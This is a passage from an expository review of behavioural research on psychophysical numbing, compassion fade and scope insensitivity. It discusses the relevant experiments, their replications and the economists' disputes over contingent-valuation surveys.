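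Psychophysical numbing concerns the difference between two points on a curve, so it has no row of its own. Saving s people out of N is worth v(N) − v(N − s). Suppose v is the square root of the number of lives at risk. Saving 4,500 of 11,000 people lowers the total from 104.9 to 80.6, a gain of about 24 units. Saving 4,500 of 250,000 lowers it from 500 to 495.5, a gain of about 4.5. The same number of lives counts for more than five times as much in the smaller group. In the freight plan, preventing the exhaust's 2 deaths would be worth 1.4 units if a reviewer considered them alone, and 0.005 units if the reviewer subtracted them from the city's 40,000 deaths a year.

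Every curve that flattens produces psychophysical numbing, provided that people think of a rescue as reducing a loss. If they instead count the people saved up from zero, saving 4,500 people has the same value in either group, 67 on the square-root curve, and the difference disappears. Psychophysical numbing also doesn't prove that the curve flattens. Someone who cares only about the share saved, 41 per cent against 1.8 per cent, will show it whatever curve describes their total concern. This matters for interpreting the experiments because most of them measure the value of a rescue and then infer a curve.

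*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) describes a study in which people judged the magnitude of wars by their death tolls. Judged magnitude grew as the death toll raised to the power of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about twice as large. But when the researchers presented the same deaths as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, and judged magnitude grew almost in proportion to the deaths. Because people's responses depended on how the number was presented, they don't have a fixed limit on how many deaths they can take into account.

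### A fixed number of lives against a larger total

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues start from the view that "a life is a life", so the value of a rescue should depend on how many people it saves and not on how many remain in danger. They tested whether people judge this way in three studies. In Study 1, 54 economics students imagined being an official of a small developing country. They considered two programmes that would bring clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera in Zaire. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each programme with one for jobs or roads at home, not with the other refugee programme, on a scale from −6 to +6 where positive numbers favour the refugees. The average rating was 0.45 for the small camp's programme and −0.20 for the large camp's.

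On the last page nearly all the students recognised that the two programmes would save the same number of lives. Even so, 44 per cent said it was better to save them in the small camp, 14 per cent preferred the large one and 42 per cent had no preference. Preferring the small camp can be reasonable, since scarce water might start a riot among 250,000 desperate people, or cured patients might catch cholera again in a crowd. But only one student mentioned riots, and seven mentioned infection, some of them as a reason to favour the large camp.

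In Study 2, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane to each of several camps, one camp at a time. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day in any camp, but it would meet 45 per cent of the need for clean water in a small camp and 2 per cent in a large one. The researchers excluded the 17 per cent of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp. They kept those who wrongly believed that it would save more in a large camp, since that mistake worked against their hypothesis. On a scale from 0 to 8, the remaining students rated the plane's benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent it to a small camp 93 per cent of the time and to a large one 59 per cent of the time.

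Study 2 also tested the flattening curve separately, by varying how much help a camp already had. The plane could raise a large camp's supply from 5 to 7 per cent of its need or from 93 to 95 per cent. On the square-root curve, rescuing the same 1,500 people is worth about four times as much in the second case, because few others remain in danger. Averaged over all the camps, the students rated help to the better-supplied camps only about half a point higher (5.73 against 5.27), and they sent the plane almost equally often (77 per cent of the time against 75). Camp size affected the ratings about four times as much as existing help did. The students seem to have judged mainly by the share of a camp's total need that the plane would meet, which was stated in the scenarios.

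In Study 3, 165 students took the role of head of a charitable foundation and said how many lives a treatment must save to deserve $10 million. For 65 per cent of them, the requirement rose with the size of the disease. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. That works out to about $1,100 per life for the rarer disease and $100 for the more common one. Another 28 per cent required the same number whatever the disease, with a median of only 100 lives, or $100,000 per life. The rising requirements may not come entirely from numbing, since a funder might expect a good treatment for a common disease to save more people and so require it to.

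The same students then ranked three treatments side by side. The first would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, the second 15,000 of 160,000 and the third 20,000 of 290,000. This time 60 per cent ranked them by the number of lives saved and 16 per cent by the proportion. The change fits Hsee and colleagues' account of joint evaluation, since 20,000 lives is easy to judge next to 10,000. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues noted that numbing was common when the question emphasised the size of the disease and less common when it emphasised what the treatment would achieve.

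### The replications that found the opposite

Ziano and colleagues repeated Studies 1 and 2 in five rounds of data collection with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The result of Study 1 reversed all three times. People gave higher priority to the 4,500 lives in the camp of 250,000 than to the 4,500 in the camp of 11,000, a pattern that Ziano and colleagues call psychophysical sensitization. Study 2 replicated both times. The table gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation that camp size accounts for after variation due to other factors is set aside.

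| | Original | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: camps compared with programmes at home | 0.14, favouring the small camp | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, all favouring the large camp |
| Study 2: each camp rated alone | 0.55, favouring small camps | 0.62 and 0.24, both favouring small camps |

These figures look larger than the effect sizes in earlier sections partly because each person rated both sizes of camp. The analysis can therefore remove stable differences between generous and ungenerous people, so camp size accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation. The direction of the results is more informative than their size. FORRT's entry for *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* lists the outcome as mixed, but an average of the five rounds would hide two opposite effects, each of which appeared every time.

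The original Study 1 may have gone the other way by chance, since its interval, from 0.02 to 0.28, only just excludes zero. The students also answered in the summer of 1994, when the Rwandan refugees were constantly in the news, and what they knew may have affected their answers. Ziano and colleagues list knowledge as a possible influence, along with political ideology, a tendency to put one's own country first, whether people evaluate options together or separately, and the procedure for comparing them.

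Another puzzle is that Studies 1 and 2 disagree, although they belong to the same project. The reason is probably that they set up the comparison differently. In Study 1, people choosing between refugees abroad and jobs at home have to judge how serious the emergency is, and a camp of 250,000 sounds more serious than a camp of 11,000. Study 2 has no rival programme, and its descriptions state that the plane will raise the supply from 5 to 50 per cent in the small camp or from 5 to 7 per cent in the large one, which makes the large camp look like a poor use of a plane. If this is right, a large total can raise concern when people read it as a measure of the problem and lower concern when they read it as the denominator of a fraction. Adding the percentages to Study 1, or removing them from Study 2, would test the idea.

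### Proportions and groups

Psychologists call the preference for saving a larger share proportion dominance. It can appear even when the total at risk is not large. In an experiment Slovic describes, students who read that an airport-safety measure would save 98 per cent of 150 lives at risk supported it more strongly than students who read that it would save 150 lives. Even saving 85 per cent of the 150 drew more support than saving all of them. Slovic's explanation is that 98 per cent is obviously close to the maximum, while 150 lives is "diffusely good" and hard to judge on its own. An effect like this can arise without numbing, because a percentage is easier to interpret than a count.

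The preference for saving a larger share of a smaller group also persists when people see both numbers. Bartels and Burnett (2011), in *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking*, cite an earlier experiment on an anthrax attack in which people could save 225 of the 300 people expected to die in one city or 230 of the 920 expected to die in another. Nearly half chose to save the 225. Some psychologists have explained such choices as a confusion between relative and absolute quantities. Bartels and Burnett object that this confusion should disappear when people can easily see that the two conflict, and that people who reflected on the conflict still cared about more than the number of lives saved.

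Bartels and Burnett propose that people give more weight to the share of victims saved when they picture the victims as one group rather than as separate individuals. In their main experiment, 30 students saw rows of figures on a screen and chose between saving more individuals and saving a larger share. Some students saw the figures come in from different directions and others saw them move in formation, but the final picture was the same. On a scale from 0 (strongly preferring the larger number) to 1 (strongly preferring the larger share), students who saw the figures move together averaged 0.56 and the others 0.34. The same pattern appeared in a further experiment, in which 50 students judged which choice was morally required.

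The design is neat because only the movement differed, but with 15 students in each group the estimate is very imprecise. The effect size d is about 0.9, with a confidence interval from below 0.2 to above 1.6. The explanation may still help account for the preference for the larger share. Three decades of experiments, including Jenni and Loewenstein's work on the reference group, have found that preference in one form or another.

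### Whether concern falls after the first victim

Slovic most wanted to explain why the public and its leaders do so little about genocide. Diminishing sensitivity can't account for this, because even if each additional death adds less concern, total concern should remain strong as deaths mount. Slovic therefore proposed that feeling itself collapses, and borrowed the term psychic numbing from Robert Jay Lifton, who had used it to describe how survivors and rescue workers at Hiroshima stopped feeling in order to function. On Slovic's account, people help when they feel something, and feeling depends on attention and mental images, which a single person evokes better than a crowd. Since feeling is unreliable, Slovic argues, countries should commit themselves in advance, through laws and institutions, to act against mass murder.

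Generalizing from experiments to genocide is a big step, and Slovic says the account needs further testing. In all of 2004, ABC's nightly news spent 18 minutes on the killings in Darfur, NBC's spent 5 and CBS's spent 3. Many Americans may have barely noticed the genocide, rather than noticed it and felt little. Donors gave more than $1 billion after the tsunami of December 2004, which had an enormous death toll and vivid coverage.

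Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, looked for the number of victims at which help begins to fall. They told Swedish students about Rokia, about a boy called Moussa, or about both. In a hypothetical version with 208 students, the average pledge was 37.7 kronor out of 70 for one child and 26.3 for two. When 168 students could give real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5. The researchers reported this smaller gap as significant at 0.05, but they used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives a p value of about 0.10.

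In their next experiment they used electrodes on the face to measure feeling. They recorded activity in the zygomaticus major, which pulls the cheeks back in a smile, and the corrugator supercilii, which draws the brows together in a frown. Each of 107 students saw one, two and eight children at different times and decided how much to give. Both donations and smile-muscle activity fell as the number of children rose.

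| | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift, in kronor | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Smile muscle (standardised) | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Frown muscle (standardised) | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Correlation of smile muscle with gift | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Frown-muscle activity did not change reliably and did not explain how much people gave. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that a single child arouses a pleasant feeling about helping, and that this feeling fades as the number of children grows, which reduces donations. Kogut and Ritov had instead attributed the singularity effect to distress, an unpleasant feeling. Smile-muscle activity may reflect the pleasure a person expects from giving more than sympathy for the child. Donations fell modestly, by about 14 per cent from one child to eight.

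Västfjäll and colleagues then described some of the children as a family and showed them in one photograph. Students pledged 31.8 kronor for a single child, 25.9 for two unrelated children and 20.0 for eight, but 32.9 for a family of two and 32.1 for a family of eight. The family of eight drew about as much as one child, which fits the flat line in the table. Bartels and Burnett conclude that seeing a group makes people less responsive to the number of lives, but their students could save only part of each group, whereas these students pledged money for the whole family. Grouping may help victims when people can help the entire group and hurt them when the help reaches a small fraction of it.

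In Västfjäll and colleagues' last experiment, which concerned deaths instead of donations, 559 students in Oregon chose between two plans for a train leaking toxic gas. One plan carried equal chances of 60 deaths and 40 deaths. The other carried equal chances of 150 deaths and none, and about half the students chose it. When its better outcome was changed from no deaths to the death of one named engineer, 34 per cent chose it, although expected deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5. The figure was 33 per cent with two named engineers and 40 per cent with three, a rise that was not statistically reliable. The researchers interpret the large drop at one victim as a response to an identified person. But many students had said they were attracted by the chance of no deaths, which any single death, named or not, would have removed.

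### Limited feeling or suppressed feeling

Slovic and Västfjäll treat weak feeling for large groups as a limit on what people can feel. In *Escaping Affect* (2011), Cameron and Payne argue that people could feel a great deal for large groups but stop themselves because they expect the feeling to be overwhelming or the help to be expensive. If Cameron and Payne are right, people could feel more for large groups by no longer suppressing the feeling, which would not work if they had reached the limit of their capacity.

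Cameron and Payne first tested whether people expect helping more victims to be more expensive. Among 61 students, those who read about eight children in Darfur expected helping to be more expensive than those who read about one (4.47 against 3.31 on a seven-point scale). In Experiment 1, 120 students read about one child or eight, and half of them expected to be asked later how much they would donate. Students who did not expect the question felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who did expect it felt slightly more for one child, but not reliably so (p = 0.28). The evidence for suppression was that the effect of the number of children differed between the two groups (p = 0.03).

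In Experiment 2, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt about one, four or eight children, and then completed a questionnaire on how well they control their emotions. Only students who reported controlling their emotions well were less upset by larger groups. Their feelings for many children did not rise and then drop, so Cameron and Payne infer that they prevented the feeling from arising. In Experiment 3, concern fell as the number of children grew among students told to dampen their emotions, but not among those told to let themselves feel them.

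*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated Experiment 1 with 1,177 Americans online. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a donation request (d ≈ 0.28), and the contrast that had supported the suppression account did not reappear (p = 0.91). The amounts people said they would give did not differ reliably. People's mood fell further after seeing eight children than after seeing one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they suppressed their feelings.

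Hagman and colleagues also found a flaw in the design, because the instruction barely changed whether people expected a donation request. About 59 per cent of those who had heard nothing about a donation expected a request anyway, perhaps because pictures of suffering children look like charity appeals, and a third of those told to expect one did not. They still found no sign of suppression when they sorted people by what they said they had expected. The retest does not address Experiments 2 and 3, so suppression may occur in some circumstances. It does not support limited capacity either, although Slovic and Västfjäll belonged to the team. Eight children aroused more compassion than one, which should not happen if feeling peaks at a single victim.

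### The pooled evidence

Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many?*, combined 41 studies of compassion fade, with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people. People reliably said they would help larger groups of victims less, and they did help them less. They also expected helping a larger group to feel less good and make less difference. Empathetic concern, or feeling for the victims themselves, did not fall reliably as the number of victims grew.

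If that pattern is right, "compassion fade" is a misleading name, because help fades while compassion stays about the same. It is less clear whether help falls because people doubt what a gift will achieve. In Västfjäll and colleagues' experiment with hypothetical donations, students thought a gift was less likely to make a real difference for two children than for one, but that belief did not explain the smaller pledges.

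The pooled samples average only about 140 people, so publication bias could account for part of the decline. The pool also predates the two large retests, by Majumder and colleagues and by Hagman and colleagues. They add about 3,000 people, and neither found a reliable drop in help or feeling from one child to eight.

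## Whether the value people state follows the size of the harm

Government agencies sometimes need to put a price on things nobody sells, such as a clean coastline or a population of wild birds. One method is contingent valuation, a survey that describes a programme and asks people what they would pay for it. The answers can affect what an oil company owes after a spill, and economists have argued for decades about whether to trust them. Much of the argument concerns scope insensitivity, which means that people state nearly the same value even when the quantity at stake changes a lot.

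Researchers usually use a scope test to check whether stated value follows the size of the harm. They randomly divide people into groups, describe a smaller programme to one group and a larger one to another, and see whether the second group offers more. Each person sees only one programme, which makes this a separate evaluation. In an internal scope test, the same person values both programmes and may raise the second answer just to be consistent with the first.

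### Birds in oil ponds

William Desvousges and colleagues published the best-known failure of a scope test in 1993. They gave shoppers in Atlanta malls questionnaires about birds that die in oil-holding ponds. Some shoppers read that a programme would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) and *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001) both report average offers of $80, $78 and $88. The differences were not statistically significant, and the median offer was $25 in all three groups.

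Scope elasticity is the percentage change in stated value for a one per cent change in quantity. It is the same as the exponent β in the curves for numbers of victims. For a large change, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the values divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the quantities. For the birds, that is ln(88/80) divided by ln(200,000/2,000), or 0.095 divided by 4.6, which is about 0.02. At that elasticity, doubling the number of birds adds about 1.4 per cent to what people offer. The implied price per bird falls from 4 cents for 2,000 birds to less than a twentieth of a cent for 200,000.

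In other surveys from the same period, the values people stated also changed little with the size of the harm, though to differing degrees. David Schkade and John Payne had 87 people think aloud as they answered the bird questionnaire. Peter Diamond and colleagues asked about protecting wilderness from development, either in one large area or in all 57 areas, which together cover about ten times as much land. The elasticities in the table are calculated from the averages Carson gives.

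| Survey | Change in quantity | Average offers | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping malls | 100 times | $80 and $88 | 0.02 |
| Birds, thinking aloud | 100 times | $84 and $122 | 0.08 |
| Birds, thinking aloud, without the six highest offers | 100 times | $38 and $61 | 0.10 |
| Wilderness, one area against all 57 | about 10 times | $29 and $79 | 0.44 |

### Pricing a mental picture

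The psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised the problem at a workshop in 1984, nearly a decade before the bird study. He showed a graph from a telephone survey in which people in Ontario seemed willing to pay almost as much to protect fishing in one small region as in the whole province. He suggested that the answers expressed an ideology about the environment. In 1992 he and Jack Knetsch proposed a related explanation, that people are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. Contributing to save 2,000 birds may feel about as good as contributing to save 200,000.

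Kahneman later proposed a more specific mechanism, in which people judge a large set of things by picturing a typical member and judging that. The question about the ponds brings to mind one bird soaked in oil, and the amount people say they would pay reflects how upsetting that picture is. The number of birds isn't in the picture, so it hardly affects the amount.

Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich tested a similar idea in experiments from 2004, distinguishing valuation by feeling from valuation by calculation. In one experiment, people said what they would donate to save either one panda or four. When dots represented the pandas, people offered clearly more for four than for one. When photographs represented them, people offered about the same for either number. The photographs apparently made people go by feeling, which responds to a panda being in danger but hardly to how many are.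 The elasticity described above would be near 0 for someone who goes by feeling and nearer to 1 for someone who calculates. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, count this as some evidence that emotional material reduces sensitivity to scope, but they also cite contrary results from a 2011 paper by Gong and Baron.

The bird study can't distinguish between these accounts. People would state the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 whether they were valuing one oil-soaked bird, paying for moral satisfaction or drawing on a budget of $25 a year for good causes.

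### Lives in public policy

Dickert and colleagues write about how officials and charities value human lives, rather than about shoppers. They suspected that people say every life has equal value but then choose differently. In a small study, 41 people in Vienna imagined distributing up to 5,000 euros in an African village of 100 people with a severe food shortage. They saw three graphs of how the money could change as the number of hungry people grew. In one the amount rose in a straight line, in another it rose ever more slowly, and in the third it started high and then fell. Participants rated the straight line highest. When they had to pick one graph, roughly three quarters chose the straight line and nobody chose the falling curve.

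The same people then chose between two food projects, one that would save 102 of 115 people at risk and one that would save 105 of 247. About two thirds of those who answered preferred the first, which saves three fewer lives. Dickert and colleagues take this as a sign that stated principles don't govern choices. The example is weak evidence for that, because three lives is a small sacrifice and the projects differ far more in the share of people they save than in the number. It again shows a preference for saving a larger proportion, but it provides little evidence of how people respond when the numbers of lives saved differ a hundredfold.

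The contrast is starker in actual aid. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which affected about 3 million people, donors gave more than $3 billion, or about $1,000 a person. The floods in Pakistan that year affected about 20 million people and drew $2.2 billion, or about $110 a person. Dickert and colleagues caution that help may have been easier to deliver in Pakistan. A bigger problem with the comparison is that "affected" covers very different harms. The earthquake killed more than 100,000 people and the floods about 2,000, so a donor who cared only about the number of deaths would also have sent more to Haiti.

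Dickert and colleagues recommend that organisations replace intuition with procedure. An agency could decide in advance how many lives must be at risk before it responds, or require officials to justify inaction as well as action. They also mention asking people to value one life before they value many, and giving comparative figures for victims.

### What economists found wrong with the surveys

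Richard Carson, an economist who had worked on the State of Alaska's study of the Exxon Valdez damage, replied that scope insensitivity comes mostly from bad surveys. The other side had an equally clear interest, since Exxon sponsored the bird, think-aloud and wilderness studies after its tanker ran aground in 1989.

Carson faults the bird study for relying on forms that shoppers filled in themselves, for a sample with many young people, and for a few very high offers that distort the averages. The wording may also have mattered, because the questionnaire described the three quantities as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which would all look small to a shopper who went by the percentages.

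After trimming the extreme offers, Carson fitted a line relating the average offer to the percentage of birds saved and found a statistically significant rise (p = 0.001). The rise is still small. If 200,000 birds are 2 per cent of the population, the line goes from about $48 for the smallest programme to about $64 for the largest, an elasticity of about 0.07. Carson concedes that even the trimmed averages don't rise steadily and that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

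The think-aloud study is weaker evidence that stated values fail to follow the size of the harm. Schkade and Payne tested whether the three groups differed at all, without using the order that economic theory predicts. With fewer than 31 people in each group, their test had little chance of finding a difference. Carson tested whether stated values rose with the number of birds and found that they did (p < 0.05, one-sided). Dropping the two highest offers, of $1,000 and $1,200, was enough to put the averages in the expected order.

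Carson also reexamines the older evidence. Kahneman's graph of the Ontario lakes came with no statistical test, and by Carson's reading people offered about 50 per cent more for the whole province than for the small region. In the 1992 survey, the average offer was $136 among people asked first about "environmental services", $152 among those asked first about disaster preparedness, and $123 among those asked first about rescue equipment and personnel. Kahneman and Knetsch meant each good to include the next, but Carson points out that a person who hears "environmental services" has little reason to think of earthquakes and ambulances.

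Carson draws the general lesson that people may be valuing something other than what the researcher described. Suppose one version of a survey asks people to pay for a habitat to protect five endangered species, and another asks them to pay for the same habitat to protect two of the five. A sensible person will realise that the habitat protects all five either way and will offer the same amount. People may also doubt that a government will deliver a very large programme, which makes the larger promise worth less to them than it seems.

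In 2020 Lopes and Kipperberg examined several of these explanations together, with a survey about preventing oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. At first, the only reliable difference was that people offered more to prevent the very large spill than the small one. Offers followed spill size more closely once the analysis accounted for how likely people thought the programme was to work and excluded those whose later answers suggested that they had not taken the scenario as intended. *Investigating Insensitivity to Scope* (Powe and Bateman, 2004) had examined the same kind of doubt in a study of a British wetland, where comparing offers for the whole area and for part of it gave mixed results. Studies like these show that doubt contributes to flat answers, but they can't show that it explains all of them, because people who doubt a programme may also differ from the rest in other ways.

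### When a flat answer is consistent

If every bird is worth the same, it seems a person who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds should pay $8,000 for 200,000. Nobody in the mall would have offered that much. There are several reasons, some stronger than others, to expect a reasonable person's offer to rise less than proportionally with the number of birds (an elasticity below 1).

Limited income is a poor explanation for why stated values fail to rise in proportion to the harm, though it is the most obvious one. Suppose a person earns $40,000 a year, values every bird equally, and finds each further dollar harder to give up as less money remains. On the usual logarithmic assumption, the most this person would pay for N birds is y(1 − e^(−kN)), where y is income and k measures the worth of one bird. Someone who would pay at most $80 for 2,000 birds would then pay up to about $7,300 for 200,000,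 which is nearly in proportion (an elasticity of 0.98). Income barely limits the $80 payment because it is such a small part of $40,000.

The result is very different if the person has set aside only $100 for wildlife. With y at $100, the same formula gives $80 for 2,000 birds and almost $100 for both of the larger programmes, an elasticity of about 0.05. That is close to what the shoppers said. People do keep rough budgets like this, and it isn't irrational, but their answers then measure the size of the budget and almost nothing about how much worse it is to lose 200,000 birds than 2,000.

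Doubt that the programmes would work can explain the similar amounts by itself only if the doubt is extreme. Consider someone who would otherwise pay in proportion to the number of birds saved and who gives the small programme a 90 per cent chance of success. They would offer $80 for the small programme and $88 for the large one only if they gave the large one about a 1 per cent chance. If the value they place on saving birds rises only with the square root of the number, a 10 per cent chance for the large programme is enough.

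Each additional bird may also matter less than the one before. A person who wants the species to survive has no reason to pay much more once its survival is safe. *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values*, a working paper from the University of Guelph in Canada, uses one theoretical model to reconcile much of the dispute over scope. Carson notes that economic theory doesn't strictly rule out a value that stops rising altogether. People may even prefer the smaller quantity. Heberlein and colleagues asked property owners in northern Wisconsin about populations of 300 and 800 wolves, among other goods, when the area had about 200 wolves. Someone could easily want 300 wolves nearby and not 800. The researchers also suggest that people may know and like one chain of lakes better than the 2,300 lakes around it.

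These defences fit birds and lakes better than risks of death. In an earlier example, each resident of a city paid $5 to remove a 1-in-2-million yearly risk of death, which puts the value of a statistical life at $10 million. Removing a risk ten times as large should be worth nearly $50 to the same resident, who can afford it and has no reason to value further reductions in risk less than the first. With an elasticity of 0.02, the resident would offer about $5.24, and the value of a statistical life would drop to about $1 million. An analyst could then make preventing a death from a dispersed risk seem worth about a tenth as much by asking about a risk ten times as large.

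A person's answers would be irrational, then, if they couldn't all be true of the same person. One example is offering less for a programme than for a part of it, when the person believes in both and dislikes nothing in the rest. Another is giving values that don't add up. Suppose someone would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. After paying for the first 2,000, they should be willing to pay only about $8 for the other 198,000. If they offer another $80 instead, their answers contradict each other. Desvousges, Mathews and Train have reported that stated values fail a test of this kind. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, disputes this, arguing that their data are poor and that the failure disappears with other ways of estimating the average. Whitehead discloses having worked for Florida on a damage study against the oil company BP.

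The shoppers' answers don't contradict each other in this way, because each shopper gave only one. The averages come from three groups, and any shopper may have had consistent preferences.

### Reviews of the scope tests

Most scope tests find that the value people state rises at least somewhat with the size of the harm. Heberlein and colleagues count four failures and two mixed results among the 22 studies in Carson's review. They see this failure rate as a problem, and suggest that we would doubt the theory of gravity if one rock in five didn't fall.

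Passing a scope test shows that people said they would pay reliably more for the larger programme, but the increase may still be far too small to make sense. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, looked for studies that let readers judge the size of the response and found only three. They thought the response was too small in a fourth, well-regarded survey on water pollution. The researchers who ran that survey replied that the critics had misread it (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016, *On the adequacy of scope test results*).

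The longest recent review is by Burrows, Newman and colleagues, in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods…*, a 2017 chapter in a book that BP funded after the Deepwater Horizon spill. They graded studies as passing, failing or mixed, and suggested elasticities of 0.2 and 0.5 as possible thresholds for an adequate response. In the bird study, people would have offered about $200 for the largest programme at an elasticity of 0.2, and $800 at 0.5. Whitehead objects that economic theory doesn't single out those numbers, that a plausible elasticity can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that Burrows and colleagues fail at least one study whose abstract reports a pass.

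The statistical method also affects which studies pass the scope test. Many modern surveys ask each person whether they would pay a single stated price, so researchers have to estimate the average value from the share of people who accept each price. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-Analysis of Single-Bound Contingent Valuation*, re-ran 52 comparisons between groups, nine of them scope tests. Across all 52, a method that credits people only with the highest price they are known to accept found a significant difference in 60 per cent, while a common method that fits a smooth curve found one in 37 per cent. The nine scope tests are too few to support a separate conclusion. An updated version from November 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, again finds that the choice of method changes the result. Whitehead and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which single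 questions failed the scope test but a series of questions to each person passed it.

The dispute is unlikely to end soon. According to the OECD, the economist Jerry Hausman criticised contingent valuation with Diamond in 1994 and still called it "hopeless" in 2012.

### Payment and concern

Scope insensitivity and numbing are easy to confuse because both can appear as a flat curve. Numbing concerns how much people feel or care as the number of victims grows, while a scope test records how much money they offer. A respondent may find the death of 200,000 birds far worse than the death of 2,000 and still offer $25 in either case, because that is all they can spare.

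In earlier experiments, people's feelings and judgments followed the size of a harm more closely than the money they offered did. In Hagman and colleagues' retest, compassion rose with the number of children, but pledges did not rise reliably. People who judged the magnitude of wars, with no money involved, responded far more to the number of deaths than the shoppers did to the number of birds.

The reviewer of the freight plan pays nothing to reject it, so a small budget is no excuse for objecting no more to 200 deaths a year from exhaust than to 2. The surveys of shoppers are therefore poor evidence that reviewers will respond that weakly. But if Kahneman is right that people judge a typical victim and leave out the number, a reviewer who reads "deaths from exhaust" could do the same, picturing one person with a failing heart.

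## How people judge harm divided among many

Taking $1 from each of a million people causes the same total financial loss as taking $1 million from one person, but people may judge the two acts very differently.

The curves relating concern to the number of victims also imply how concern changes when a fixed harm is divided among more people. Suppose that harming N people by an amount h each arouses concern of h × N^β. If a policy divides a total harm H equally among N people, each bears H/N and the concern is H × N^(β−1). This stays constant as N grows only when β is 1, meaning that every person counts equally. A loss shared by 100 people arouses a tenth of the concern it would arouse if one person bore it all when β is 0.5, and a hundredth when β is 0.

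That prediction is about small, dispersed losses that everyone affected is certain to bear. People may judge dispersed risks differently, because they tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are.

### Small costs to many payers

"One, Two, Many" (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2017, *Review of Economic Studies*) reports the most direct test. A decider chose how many units of a good to provide. Each unit could benefit the decider, a poorer participant called the receiver, or both, and cost each member of a group of payers a fixed amount. That amount was the same whether the group had 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 payers, so a group of 32 lost 32 times as much per unit as a single payer.

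Deciders provided significantly less with four payers than with one. *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (2016), the four economists' summary for general readers, reports that increasing the number of payers beyond four made no difference on average. In one game, each unit gave the decider and the receiver 1 each and cost every payer 1. With 32 payers, deciders chose 5.6 units on average, so the decider and receiver together gained 11.2 while the payers together lost 179.2.

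People can make such choices for reasons other than insensitivity to numbers. A selfish decider ignores the payers however many there are. A decider who wants only to make the receiver and the payers equally well off also has no reason to count the payers. To separate these motives, the economists used games in which only the decider gained and games in which only the receiver did. When only the decider gained, about 40 per cent of people were insensitive to group size without being completely selfish. When only the receiver gained, roughly as many were insensitive, not counting those who cared only about equality. These people gave the payers some weight, but no more to a large group than to a small one.

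Schumacher and colleagues also estimate that around 65 per cent of people were insensitive in at least one of the two settings. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.63 they report between the two kinds of insensitivity. If 40 per cent of people were insensitive in each setting, a combined share of 65 per cent means that 15 per cent were insensitive in both, which is about what chance would produce. A correlation of 0.63 implies a larger overlap and a combined share nearer to half.

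An earlier version of the experiment, *Us and Them* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2014), shows the choices in more detail. It involved 383 students in Munich, and the number of payers in a game was 1, 3, 6 or 40. The decider and each payer started with 15 tokens and the receiver with 5, and each token was worth half a euro. Every student made choices as the decider in twelve games, and a random draw then determined each student's role and which game counted. The screen showed what each person would get and the total for the whole group, so nobody had to calculate the harm.

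In one game, the students deciding had nothing to gain. Each unit they provided gave the receiver 1 token and took 1 token from each payer. They provided an average of 3.32 units when there were 6 payers and 3.40 when there were 40. The average student in the largest group therefore took 136 tokens from the payers to give the receiver 3.4. The table shows the average number of units by type of student, based on how students shared their own money with the receiver in separate games.

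| Type of student | 1 payer | 3 payers | 6 payers | 40 payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly selfish (61%) | 4.88 | 3.52 | 3.32 | 2.94 |
| Mainly helps the worst-off (32%) | 5.00 | 3.69 | 4.42 | 4.61 |
| Mainly maximises the total (8%) | 5.63 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 1.60 |

Providing 5 units leaves the receiver and every payer with 10 tokens, so a student who cares only about the worst-off should choose 5 whatever the number of payers. The choices in the second row are close to 5, which reflects a principle rather than a failure to consider the number of payers. Students who maximise the total should provide nothing when there are three or more payers, and they provided almost nothing, although there were fewer than ten of them at each group size. The mainly selfish students' choices are harder to explain, because these students had no money at stake and yet destroyed more than 100 tokens when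 there were 40 payers.

In Schumacher and colleagues' utility function for the average student, the payers' combined weight rises from one payer to three and then levels off, so β in the formula above is close to 0 for larger groups. They contrast this with a 2007 experiment on gifts by the economist James Andreoni, which gave an exponent of 0.68. At 0.68, a loss divided among 32 people would arouse a third of the concern it would arouse if one person bore it, and at 0 about 3 per cent. They suspect that the results differ because Andreoni's participants made decisions for groups of several sizes, whereas each Munich student dealt with one size and had nothing to compare it with. If so, this is another case in which people overlook a number in separate evaluation that they would take into account in joint evaluation.

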